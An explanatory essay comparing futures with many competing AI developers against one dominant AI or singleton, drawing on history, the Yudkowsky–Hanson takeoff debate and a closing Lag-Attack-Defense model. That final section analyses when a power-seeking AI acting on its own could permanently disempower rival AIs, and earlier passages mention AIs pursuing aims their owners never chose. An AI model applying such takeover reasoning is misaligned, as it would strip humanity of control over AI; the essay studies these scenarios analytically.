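# Many competing AI developers or one AI accepted by all

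## What do "one AI" and "many AIs" mean?

Several companies and governments are competing to build powerful artificial intelligence. Executives, researchers and philosophers disagree about how that competition will end and how it should end. They call an outcome with many AI systems controlled by many different groups "multipolar", and one with a single system or authority above all the rest "unipolar". Both terms come from the study of international relations.

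In mid-October 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reportedly described three endgames for AI to his staff. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* cites unnamed sources and presents the three as proposals the industry has discussed, not as Altman's own plans.

The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* describes three possible endings. In the first, companies stay separate and an international agency audits their most powerful systems before release, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors the use of nuclear energy. In the second, the leading laboratories merge or run their research through one international consortium that supplies models to member countries. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. In the third,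 one company develops self-improving AI before anybody else, comes to dominate the economy and then sets out to "melt everyone else's GPUs", which means cutting its rivals off from the chips that AI needs. Altman called this the "Eliezer plan", after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and said, "Obviously I think that one's terrible."

According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), an analysis from a Chinese business site, The Information relied on two people who knew what Altman had said at the meeting. The other press accounts retell that one report, so they don't independently confirm it. The two nicknames are also imprecise. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test models before release, which is very different from a merger. In 2022, Yudkowsky mentioned burning all GPUs to show how drastic an act would have to be to stop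 everyone else from building dangerous AI, and he wrote that he did not recommend it.

Altman reportedly favours the agency. He also told staff that OpenAI cannot afford to lose ground to its competitors. Infobae, an Argentine news site, adds that the company plans to choose within a year which ending to promote. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly proposed capability limits that separate laboratories would share.

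### A single decision-maker at the top

In each of the three endings, some body can tell every AI developer what it may build. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), gives a general term for a world with such a body at its head. A singleton is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. Even a government of the whole Earth would fail this test if independent space colonies lay within reach.

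A singleton does not have to be an AI. It could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. A superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking, could also be a singleton if nobody else were strong enough to thwart its plans. Bostrom also describes singletons with no ruler. One could arise if all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values. Another could arise from a moral code that spreads because its followers give preference to one another. Once enough agents have joined and can tell who complies, the rest have a selfish reason to join too. If the code prescribes enough to coordinate the behaviour of world society, the code and its followers together are a singleton.

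A singleton does not have to be a tyranny, and Bostrom's paper allows that one might be good, bad or neutral. Bostrom compares the inside of a singleton to a liberal democracy, where many different people pursue their own goals and elect those who govern. A machine at the top might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise go almost unnoticed in daily life. In an earlier mailing list message, Bostrom (1998) wrote that the idea "does not imply a unity of mind" and that it leaves the singleton's goals open. One possible goal would be to let everybody pursue their own ends free of coercion. All singletons share the ability to solve coordination problems on a world scale, such as ending an arms race that every side would like to leave but none dares to leave by itself.

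Writers on AI often use "singleton" more narrowly. The online textbook AI Safety Book uses "AI singleton" only for a single AI that has decisively and permanently come to dominate people and every rival system. A world republic would meet Bostrom's definition but not this one. Two people may therefore disagree about whether a singleton is desirable while one is picturing a world government and the other an AI.

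A unipolar outcome is a future shaped by one dominant AI, or by one actor that controls it. This overlaps with the idea of a singleton, but the two are different. If a company's AI ran most of the world's economy but a coalition of armies could still shut the company down, the outcome would be unipolar, but the company would not be a singleton. A world republic that governed a thousand competing AI systems would be a singleton without a dominant AI.

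A multipolar outcome is a future shaped by several AI systems or actors, none of which can overrule all the others. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) uses "multipolar" more narrowly, for a world in which one system could in principle gain a decisive strategic advantage but is held back by treaties, politics or the other systems. Takahashi defines this advantage as having an effective answer to every possible move by opponents. If AI systems reach the limits of their improvement before any of them can gain it, he calls the result an "ecosystem" of many systems that depend on one another and that people could no more switch off than they could the internet. Both cases are multipolar in the wider sense, but the ecosystem is more secure, because a broken treaty could end the first case and would not produce a winner in the second. Which case is more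 realistic depends on how big a lead a developer can build up.

### Five different counts

"One AI" and "many AIs" sound like plain numbers, but people who use the phrases are often counting different things. Altman's public remarks are a case in point. On a podcast in July 2026, as Infobae reports, he said it would be terrible for one company, one person or one model to have more power than the rest of the world combined. On another podcast, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy" In The US*, he said "I believe in pluralism", called it unstable for "one person or company or country" to become far too powerful, and argued that several companies with different approaches would serve society better than one dominant firm. A company, a person, a country and a model are four different things, and having several companies does not by itself prevent any one of them, or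 any one government, from having the last word. The debate tends to run together at least five counts:

- the number of developers, the organisations that train AI models
- the number of distinct models, where a model is a particular set of trained parameters, the numbers that training fixes and that determine how the system behaves
- the number of running copies, since one model can run as many times at once as the hardware allows
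- the number of value systems, meaning the aims and priorities on which those copies act
- the number of final decision-makers, the people, institutions or machines whose decisions nobody else can reverse.

The numbers of developers, models and copies can change independently. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, thousands of people can make altered versions of it, so the number of models grows even if no new laboratory opens. The Indian outlet ThePrint reports that OpenAI's goals include a personal artificial general intelligence, an AI that can match or surpass humans, for everyone on Earth. That would mean one developer, conceivably one model, and billions of copies.

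Copies are the hardest of the five to interpret, because it is unclear whether a million copies of one model are one agent or a million. Takahashi gives physical and mathematical reasons to doubt that they could always act as one. No signal travels faster than light, so copies on different continents must either wait for each other or act on what each already knows. In general, a network of computers can also guarantee only two of three things: keeping the same information everywhere, answering every request, and continuing to work when the links between computers fail. Another theorem shows that a single failed process can prevent a network from reaching agreement in finite time. Takahashi grants that these difficulties often disappear when the copies have time to wait. A worldwide AI might then act as one decision-maker over a week but as many over a thousandth of a second. His argument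 concerns only speed, and copies that cannot consult one another may still have the same goals because they came from the same training.

Two hypothetical cases show how much the counts can differ. In the first, all developers but one have quit, and the remaining one supplies the whole world with a single model. A Catholic hospital in Manila instructs the model to follow Church teaching on the end of life, while a clinic in Amsterdam uses it under Dutch euthanasia law. Two parties in one election use it to write speeches against each other. Each national government taxes the company and can expel it.

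In the second case, forty companies in a dozen countries train their own models by their own methods, but all are bound by one rule that nobody may train an AI beyond a fixed level of capability. An inspectorate watches every large data centre and can cut the power to any that breaks the rule. No company or state is strong enough to abolish it.

| What one counts | One model for the whole world | Forty companies under one rule |
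|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1 | 40 |
| Distinct models | 1 | Hundreds |
| Running copies | Billions | Billions |
| Value systems | Many | Many |
| Final decision-makers | About 200 governments | 1, on how capable AI may become |

The first world has one AI model and the second has hundreds, but the first has more final decision-makers. This plurality is fragile. If the company could rewrite every copy overnight, and governments depended on the model too heavily to dare expel it, the number of final decision-makers would fall from two hundred to one, possibly without customers noticing.

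In the second world, the inspectorate has final authority over AI. But if states still set their own taxes and fight over their borders, it lacks the second power in Bostrom's definition and is not a singleton. If its remit widened until it coordinated the main affairs of the world, it would become a singleton with forty competing companies inside it.

Altman's three endings differ in how many developers, models and final decision-makers they leave. An inspection agency would not reduce the number of developers or models. It would add a common decision-maker only if it could halt a release or a training run, and Huxiu observes that Altman's reported remarks left that open. Without that power, the agency would only give advice, and each company or its government would still decide. A merger would leave one developer and start a dispute over who governs it. In the third ending, the winner would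 be the only developer and the only final decision-maker, though it might still find it convenient to run many models with different instructions.

### Aligned, beneficial, accepted

The number of AIs doesn't determine whether any of them is good. Alignment is the degree to which an AI pursues what its designers or users intend, and the two groups may intend different things, as when a company trains its model to refuse a customer's sincere request. A model that does exactly what its owner wants is only as good as what the owner wants. AI Safety Book warns that a small group in control of powerful AIs could use them to lock in its own values with no regard for the broader interests of humanity. In that scenario, the AIs would cause harm because they were aligned with the group. Conversely, an AI that refused a general's order to fire on a crowd would be badly aligned with the general, but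 the crowd would be better off.

Calling an AI beneficial is a claim about its effects on people in general, and it requires a standard of what is good for them. For example, an AI might lengthen most people's lives but leave them with less say over how they live. People who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether that AI was beneficial, because they weigh health and autonomy differently.

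"Accepted by everyone" describes what people think of an AI, and people sometimes reject what benefits them or accept what harms them. Some parents refuse measles vaccination even though it saves lives, and drivers all over the world accepted leaded petrol for decades while it poisoned the air their children breathed. Acceptance also has degrees. A person may be glad to have an AI as a doctor or a tutor and still refuse to be governed by it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an older company statement, holds that "the future of humanity should be determined by humanity". This principle is about who decides, so imposing an AI on unwilling people would violate it, however good the results.

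The three claims need different evidence. Engineers can test alignment, imperfectly, by comparing what a model does with what they asked it to do. Judging benefit requires following the model's effects through society and defending a moral standard. Only the people concerned can give acceptance, and they may later change their minds. Even complete success at alignment would therefore be very little evidence of benefit or acceptance.

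The two futures are therefore defined differently. "Many developers with diverse systems" specifies how many organisations and models there are, but leaves open whether the systems do good and who has final authority. "One beneficial AI that everyone accepts" specifies a number and also assumes that the AI is beneficial and universally accepted. Comparing that ideal with ordinary competition and its conflicts assumes in advance that one side has succeeded. A fairer test compares the single AI and the group of AIs that people could plausibly get. It also allows for mixtures, such as many developers under one authority that all of them accept.

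One AI and many AIs can be compared on two questions: which outcome would be better for the people who have to live in it, and which outcome the world can reach, starting from companies and states that are already rivals. A person can consistently believe that a single good AI would be the best outcome and that there is no safe way to reach it.

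## Does human history suggest that there will be many?

Humanity has never had one government, one religion or one moral code, and many people take this as a reason to expect more than one AI. Beren, a blogger on AI alignment, observes that many agents competing in a stable way is mostly how the world works today and has worked throughout history. Beren adds that AI may change this, and that one should first ask why it has been so. As a list of premises, the argument looks like this:

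1. People have always divided into rival groups with different values, and no group has ever ruled all the others.
2. When one group has made a powerful invention, other groups have made it independently or soon copied it.
3. Groups of the same kind, companies and states, are now building AI.
4. Therefore we should expect many AIs, built by different groups and serving different values.

The argument generalises from past cases, so it cannot prove its conclusion. Its strength depends on whether its premises are true and whether AI resembles the past cases in the ways that mattered.

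### Inventions with several inventors

The claim about invention has the most data behind it. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to the summary in AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, proposing in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science* that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. Similarly, Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* reports that surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies show that two or more independent teams invented almost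 all of them at nearly the same time. The exceptions often began with an accident or an experimental mistake.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* points out that a long list of independent discoveries does not show how often they happen, and collects studies that measured the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone else had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. Only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project, which Clancy converts to a risk of about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, laboratories deposit their protein models confidentially before they publish, so researchers could look for pairs of teams working on the same protein, and found them for 2.9% of proteins. The rate among United States patents was far lower, about 0.02%.

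At such rates, a missed idea can go unpublished for a long time. If a scientist drops an idea and the chance of somebody else publishing it is 3% a year, the chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years is 0.97^20, or about 54%. At 2% a year, it is about 67%.

These figures describe average research, but the argument about AI concerns powerful inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter looked for rival efforts behind about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found some in 105 cases, counting workable descriptions and failed attempts as well as finished machines. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one inventor had succeeded or come close. He could not always establish that the inventors had worked independently. But his count may be too low in one respect, because people usually stop trying to invent something once they hear that it exists.

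Important problems attract more people, which probably explains most of the gap between Potter's rate and Clancy's. It is already clear that powerful AI would be valuable, and several well-funded developers are close behind one another, so the historical argument is strong on this point.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, warned that discoveries are "inevitable" only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem, but they rarely know how many others worked on it and failed. A discovery might stop being inevitable, at least for a while, if funders cut the number of teams to one or a few, or if each attempt became so expensive that few could afford it.

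Copying also depends on access. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation and developed different specialities. Clancy retells how Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the Soviet Union opened up, he learned that its scientists had done much work on such problems. AI developers who stopped publishing their methods might likewise keep a discovery to themselves, though this would be harder if their staff kept moving to competitors.

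Some machines are hard to copy even when everyone knows what they do. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, although China has spent years trying to build its own.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a dangerous invention that rivals soon copied. The United States first tested an atomic bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, followed in 1949, then Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had these weapons.

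Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. Germany, Japan, Sweden and others had the skill to build a bomb but decided against it. The number stayed low because most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the superpowers promised to protect their allies, and exporters restricted the sale of the necessary materials and equipment.

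The nuclear record is therefore evidence for "several" and against "everyone". However, for four years the United States was the only nuclear power, and some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted it to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy. The American government did not do so, but it could have chosen otherwise. If it had tried and succeeded, historians might now cite the atomic bomb as the invention that ended rivalry between nations.

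### One China and a divided Europe

Some regions have been more politically divided than others. For much of the last two thousand years a single state ruled most of China, while Europe had dozens or even hundreds. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng, 2018) explains the difference with a simple model.

In the model, a continent is a line with people living all along it. Rulers tax them to pay for armies, which become weaker the farther they are from their capital. Invaders may attack from one end or both. If only one end faces a severe threat, a single empire does well, because it can place its capital near that end and defend it with taxes from the whole continent. If both ends face serious threats, no capital is close to both, and several states with several capitals are more likely to survive. China's main danger came from the horsemen of the northern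 steppe, and most of its dynasties put their capitals in the north. Europeans faced Vikings, Magyars, Arabs and Ottomans from different directions.

In the model, competing rulers need large armies against one another, so they tax heavily. An emperor without equal neighbours can tax less, and in peacetime the population grows faster. But the empire defends fewer places, so when invaders break through, the damage spreads widely, whereas in a divided continent some regions usually escape. China's population did grow quickly in good times and collapse in bad ones, while Europe's was steadier. Ko, Koyama and Sng suggest that steadier growth may be better in the long run, since a collapse can undo earlier progress.

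In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel, a historian of the ancient world, argues that Europe's failure to rebuild the Roman Empire made modern economic growth possible, because states had to compete and kings shared power with churches, nobles and towns. At its height the empire ruled roughly four-fifths of all Europeans. No later ruler, from Justinian to Napoleon, held anything like that share for long.

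Having many states can limit the damage from one government's bad decision. When the king of Portugal turned Christopher Columbus down, Columbus took his plan to other courts until Castile paid for it. The Ming court ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, and China had no second court to continue them. Bostrom makes the general point that if one state adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to countries that do better.

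Division can also do harm. European rivalry brought centuries of war, and the same states that paid for exploration went on to conquer and enslave people on other continents.

Geography may explain much of why China unified and Europe stayed divided. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Mark Koyama, Youhong Lin and Tuan-Hwee Sng, 2023) simulates history on a map divided into small cells. Each cell begins as an independent state. Neighbours fight, more productive land gives its owner more resources, and mountains and other rough terrain make conquest harder. In most runs China unifies and Europe stays divided. Either the terrain or the large area of fertile land in northern China is enough to produce this result.

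These studies weaken the first premise. If division came simply from human nature, China and Europe should have been about equally divided. Much of the division seems to have come from mountains, distance and the position of enemies. None of these stops software from spreading. Laws, export controls and firewalls might divide the world's AI systems instead, but governments can change those much faster than geography changes.

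### The trend towards larger units

Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. People first lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they now also have regional alliances and global institutions. If this trend continues, it ends in a singleton, which Bostrom considers more likely than not.

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro wrote in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970) that human beings lived in independent bands and villages for about two million years. Villages began to join into larger units around 5000 BC, the first state formed around 4000 BC, and the process kept getting faster. In later work, he estimated that the world had several hundred thousand independent political units about three thousand years ago. It now has about two hundred. He extrapolated this decline to a single world state within a few centuries.

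The early figures are rough because nobody counted villages in 1000 BC. Large units can also split again, as the Roman Empire did, and the trend has recently reversed. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mainly because the European colonial empires and the Soviet Union broke up.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* finds support for both readings. The highest level of organisation has risen in human history and also in the history of life, from single cells to animals to ant colonies. Yet no state has ever ruled the whole world, and no organism has ever included all other life, except perhaps at the very beginning. The lack of a world government may be weak evidence, according to Assadi, because for most of history nobody had the technology to run one; even a Roman emperor had to wait weeks for a letter from Syria.

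Extrapolation can also miss new kinds of actor. Assadi gives the example of an observer in the year 600 who wondered whether one state would ever control the Middle East and North Africa. That observer would have studied Persia and Byzantium, but within a little over a century, Muslim armies that did not exist in 600 had conquered most of the region.

Both readings describe the past accurately. The number of independent states has never been one, but it has fallen much closer to one over several thousand years. We cannot tell from the historical record alone whether it will stay at about two hundred, rise again or continue to fall.

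### Standards that almost everyone adopted

Rival groups do sometimes all accept the same thing. Revolutionary France introduced the metric system in the 1790s, but it was so unpopular that in 1812 Napoleon allowed older units again. France made it compulsory again from 1840, and seventeen countries signed a treaty supporting it in 1875. Almost every country now uses it officially, though the United States is the best-known exception in daily life. Traders and scientists benefited from using the same units as others, and governments could enforce the change at home. Colonial rulers also imposed it on people who had no say.

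The internet's protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, spread differently. Many governments supported a rival set of rules, but the protocols in use today already worked, and anyone could adopt them for free. A network that didn't use them would have been cut off from the others. Assadi cites internet routing as an example of coordination without a central authority that can compel obedience. Countries that use the same protocols still disagree about values. China, for example, runs one of the world's largest censorship systems on them.

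In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has since ratified it. Only a few companies made the chemicals, and they were able to develop substitutes. Rich countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined.

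Smallpox eradication succeeded during the Cold War. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958, and the United States later gave it money and experts. The virus infected only humans and caused a visible rash, so health workers could find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Even then, both superpowers kept stocks of the virus, which the United States and Russia still hold.

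In all these cases, countries agreed on one narrow matter and kept their own governments, armies and religions. Most could gain by joining, whatever they thought of the other members' values. An AI that people used as a common tool for many purposes, like a unit of measurement, could conceivably spread in the same way.

There is no similar precedent for a decision-maker that everyone accepts. The closest is the United Nations Security Council, whose decisions can bind all UN members, but any of five states can veto them. Bostrom points out that the United Nations and the League of Nations each grew out of a world war. Another disaster might make governments willing to give up some power, although neither war led them to give up much.

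### Where AI differs from past rivals

The third premise, that the same kind of groups are building AI, is true at the moment, but it treats two kinds of group as one. The groups that differ most in their values are nations, religions and political movements. Most leading AI developers are companies, and the number of companies in an industry has little to do with the number of cultures they serve. People of every faith use phones, yet nearly all smartphones run on software from Apple or Google. Airbus and Boeing build most of the world's large airliners. Human diversity may create demand for AIs that behave differently, but a few suppliers, or even one whose AI has many settings, might be able to meet it.

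The larger difficulty is that AI may lack the human limits that kept past rulers in check. One such limit is that people have similar abilities. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. Even a king who is cleverer than his subjects has to sleep, and he depends on soldiers and tax collectors. An AI might surpass every rival by a wider margin than any person ever has, although this depends on how quickly competitors can catch up.

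A human ruler also cannot be in two places at once. Roman emperors had to appoint governors and generals for distant provinces, and some of these men used their armies to seize the throne. A developer can run copies of one AI, perhaps all with the same goals, in every province. In the model of China and Europe, an army weakens with distance from its capital, which limits how many borders one ruler can defend. Copies of an AI could remove part of that limit.

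Finally, a ruler's death can break up an empire. Alexander the Great's generals divided his empire after he died in 323 BC, and Charlemagne's grandsons divided his in 843. Assadi notes that values change over time partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An artificial general intelligence would have no natural lifespan. It could store its values with error correction, and if its goals drifted, someone might be able to reset it to an earlier state. An AI that enforced the same rules indefinitely would not face the crisis that comes when a bad human dictator dies.

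Copying can also favour plurality. Unlike a human leader such as Napoleon, a trained model can be copied by a spy or published by its developer for anyone to run. Copying would let one AI govern many places, but it would also let many groups have an equally capable AI. Whether it unites or divides depends on who has the copies and who can change them.

### Is AI like the printing press?

Interviewed in *Plural AI*, the technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues for many AIs by classing AI with information technologies such as the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone, rather than with nuclear weapons. He quotes a papal bull of 1501, in which Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and so required full control over the presses. Naam thinks the pope was right to fear for the Church's power, but not for the world. Martin Luther's theses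 soon circulated in print across Germany, and the Church lost its monopoly. Naam concludes that people in power tend to call a technology too dangerous when it lets ordinary people do more.

The comparison with the printing press gives a good reason to distrust anyone who asks for exclusive control of AI. It is weaker as a prediction, because the press did not break the Church's monopoly by itself. Printing spread power in a Europe that was already divided. Luther survived because the Elector of Saxony protected him, and printers whose books were banned in one town could often move to another. In the Ottoman Empire, the first press for books in Turkish opened only in the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about the reasons, but the delay shows that printing spread at different speeds under different political orders.

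The main reply to Naam is that AI can act by itself. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that a printing press could copy a book but could not write one or decide which books to print, whereas AI can make decisions and produce ideas. Ten thousand AIs might give power to their owners, as ten thousand presses did, or they might pursue aims that none of their owners chose. In that case, we could no longer work out how many independent actors there are by counting the human groups.

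Naam says he would reconsider his preference if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of human extinction. He and his critics therefore disagree mainly about what AI systems can do, which the history of printing cannot show.

### How much the argument can support

The historical argument is strongest as a forecast of how AI will be built. When many capable groups work on an obviously important problem, usually more than one comes close to solving it. So it would be surprising if only one developer ever built very powerful AI, unless it used an early lead to stop the others or governments agreed to stop them.

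As a forecast of the long-term outcome, the argument is much weaker. Past plurality depended partly on distance, on similar human abilities and on the deaths of rulers, and AI could make all three matter less. The trend towards larger political units is also evidence against a plural outcome. History gives some reason to start by expecting many AIs, but direct evidence about the size of leads, the speed of copying and the cost of catching up should count for more. Separate inventors can make much the same thing, as Edison and Swan did with the light bulb, so the record of inventions is also weak evidence of how much the resulting AIs will differ in their values.

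The argument gives even less support to the idea that having many AIs is desirable. People lived with smallpox for thousands of years, and that was no reason to keep it. Competition can also lead to outcomes that nobody wanted, and Assadi gives the rise of farming as an example. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, and the larger groups won the fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although most people would probably not have chosen it. Competition among many AIs could also change the world in ways that most people would not choose.

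History does offer evidence about particular benefits and costs. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, well over a hundred thousand Protestants fled to the Netherlands, England, Prussia and elsewhere. They could escape because Louis did not rule those countries. A world with several independent authorities leaves people somewhere to flee, but having several AI companies would not if they were all under the authority people needed to escape.

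## Could one developer or one AI pull ahead of all the others?

Several developers will probably come close to building very powerful AI. One could still dominate the rest if it turned an early lead into a decisive strategic advantage, which would leave its opponents with no effective response.

This is a demanding standard, and even a monopoly on the atomic bomb may not have met it. In mid-1946 the United States had only about nine bombs, and the Soviet army was strong enough to respond to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. A company whose AI model is a month ahead of its competitors' would normally fall far short of the standard. But some researchers think a month could be enough, because of how AI might improve itself.

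### AI that improves AI

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design a better machine than they could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

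Whether there is an explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. Suppose an AI's research raises its capability, C, at the rate dC/dt = kC^r, where k is a constant. Nobody knows the value of r for AI research. If r is 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, because the remaining problems get harder faster than the AI gets better at solving them. If r is more than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, until something else limits growth, such as a shortage of chips.

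### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about this on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. They agreed that AI could transform the world but disagreed about whether the change would start in one place and stay there.

Yudkowsky expected a fast, local takeoff. Scientists improve their tools and methods but cannot redesign their own brains. An AI that could rewrite its own code would not have this limit. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. As long as each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly less than one other atom to split, the reaction died out. When the average reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky thought an AI project might similarly progress slowly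 for years, then cross a threshold and go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours, leaving its competitors no time to respond. He also noted that human brains are larger than chimpanzee brains but similar in design, yet only humans went to the Moon. He took this as a sign that a few design improvements can have enormous effects.

Hanson expected fast growth too, but spread over many firms. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people were hunter-gatherers, every thousand years after they began to farm, and every fifteen years after the Industrial Revolution. Another such jump might shorten the doubling time to weeks. But no single farm or factory ever outgrew the rest of the world, because people copied, bought and stole good ideas. Hanson thought a mind is useful mainly because it contains many pieces of knowledge, so a small team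 could not collect them faster than the rest of the world combined and would do better to specialise and trade.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether intelligence depends more on a few general insights or on a large stock of detailed knowledge. They also disagreed about whether AI projects could easily use each other's work. Hanson expected projects to exchange parts, as companies in other industries do, while Yudkowsky thought their designs would differ too much.

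Events since then have partly supported each of them. As Hanson's picture would suggest, today's leading models learned from vast amounts of human writing, cost fortunes to train, and come from several companies. When OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before they answer, in September 2024, competitors had similar models within months. On the other hand, a fairly simple and general learning method produced these systems. It did far better than Cyc, a project Hanson had praised in the debate, which spent decades entering facts by hand. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. After three days, it could beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning a hundred games to none. Yudkowsky counted this in his favour, and Hanson replied that a result in a board game is little evidence about a whole economy.

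Neither of them has yet been proved right about the decisive period, when AI does most of the research.

### How quickly would capability have to double?

Suppose that two developers follow the same growth curve and one is seven weeks behind. If capability doubles every D weeks, the leader's AI is always 2^(7/D) times as capable as the follower's. The lead in time never changes, but its importance depends heavily on D:

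| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a seven-week lead |
|---|---|
| Year | 1.1 times |
| Seven weeks | 2 times |
| Week | 128 times |

A small lead can become an overwhelming one only if capability doubles in much less time than the nearest rival needs to close the gap. If growth is slower than exponential, the follower's capability becomes a larger fraction of the leader's, even if the follower stays seven weeks behind.

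The doubling time depends on more than how fast an AI thinks. If a developer needs three months to train each new generation, a seven-week lead is too short for even one round of improvement, however quickly the AI comes up with ideas. New chips and power stations take even longer to build. Improvement could be faster if an AI learned continuously, or if it improved the software around a model without retraining the model.

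### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Greater capability does not defeat anyone until its owner, or the AI itself, uses it. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of when the first powerful AI could eliminate its rivals. The actors in their model are AIs that plan ahead, seek power and act on their own. One could put companies or governments in their place, although people would usually act more slowly. The model uses four lengths of time:

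- takeoff time (TT), from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is acting freely and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence
- lag time (LT), from the start of the first AI's takeoff to the start of the second's
- attack time (AT), which the first AI needs to plan and carry out an attack
- defence time (DT), which the second AI needs to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence in place. The first AI can attack after TT + AT. The second starts later, so its defence is ready after LT + TT + DT. The first AI wins if

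TT + AT < LT + TT + DT.

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it drops out:

AT < LT + DT.

For example, suppose that an attack takes ten days to prepare, a defence takes five, and the second AI lags the first by seven days. The first AI attacks ten days after its takeoff ends, but the second isn't ready to defend itself until the twelfth day. The result is the same whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years, because both AIs have to go through it.

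This result is surprising because the debate had largely been about the speed of takeoff. It depends on takeoff taking equally long for both AIs. Speed could also matter indirectly. A very fast takeoff might produce an AI capable enough to need only hours to attack, while a slow one would give rivals more time to copy the leader and so reduce the lag.

Nobody knows the exact times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each of them an average and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely it may vary. If the times are independent and follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, it is easy to calculate the probability that one AI wins. They give two examples, in which the unit could be days:

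| Lag time | Attack time | Defence time | Probability that one AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, SD 3 | 6, SD 1 | 3, SD 1 | About 1 |
| 15, SD 3 | 30, SD 3 | 3, SD 1 | About 0.003 |

The leader wins if its margin, LT + DT − AT, is above zero. In the first example, the average margin is 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 days. The standard deviation is √(3² + 1² + 1²), or about 3.3 days, so a margin below zero is practically impossible. In the second example, the average margin is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 days. To win, the leader would need a margin about 2.75 standard deviations above average, which has a probability of about 0.003.

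Small changes to the second example make a large difference to the leader's chance. If the average attack time fell from 30 days to 15, the same formula would put it at about 75%. The low probability in the original example also depends on assuming little uncertainty about the times. If the standard deviations of the lag and the attack time were ten days instead of three, with the original averages, the leader's chance would be about 20%. The real uncertainty is surely much greater than three days.

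A cruder method needs only a ranking of the times. The leader always wins if the lag is longer than the attack time, because its rival is still in takeoff when the attack comes. The leader also always wins if defence takes longer than attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months, and attack and defence only days. This person gives a total probability of 92% to the rankings in which the leader must win, so they should put the chance of a unipolar outcome at 92% or higher.

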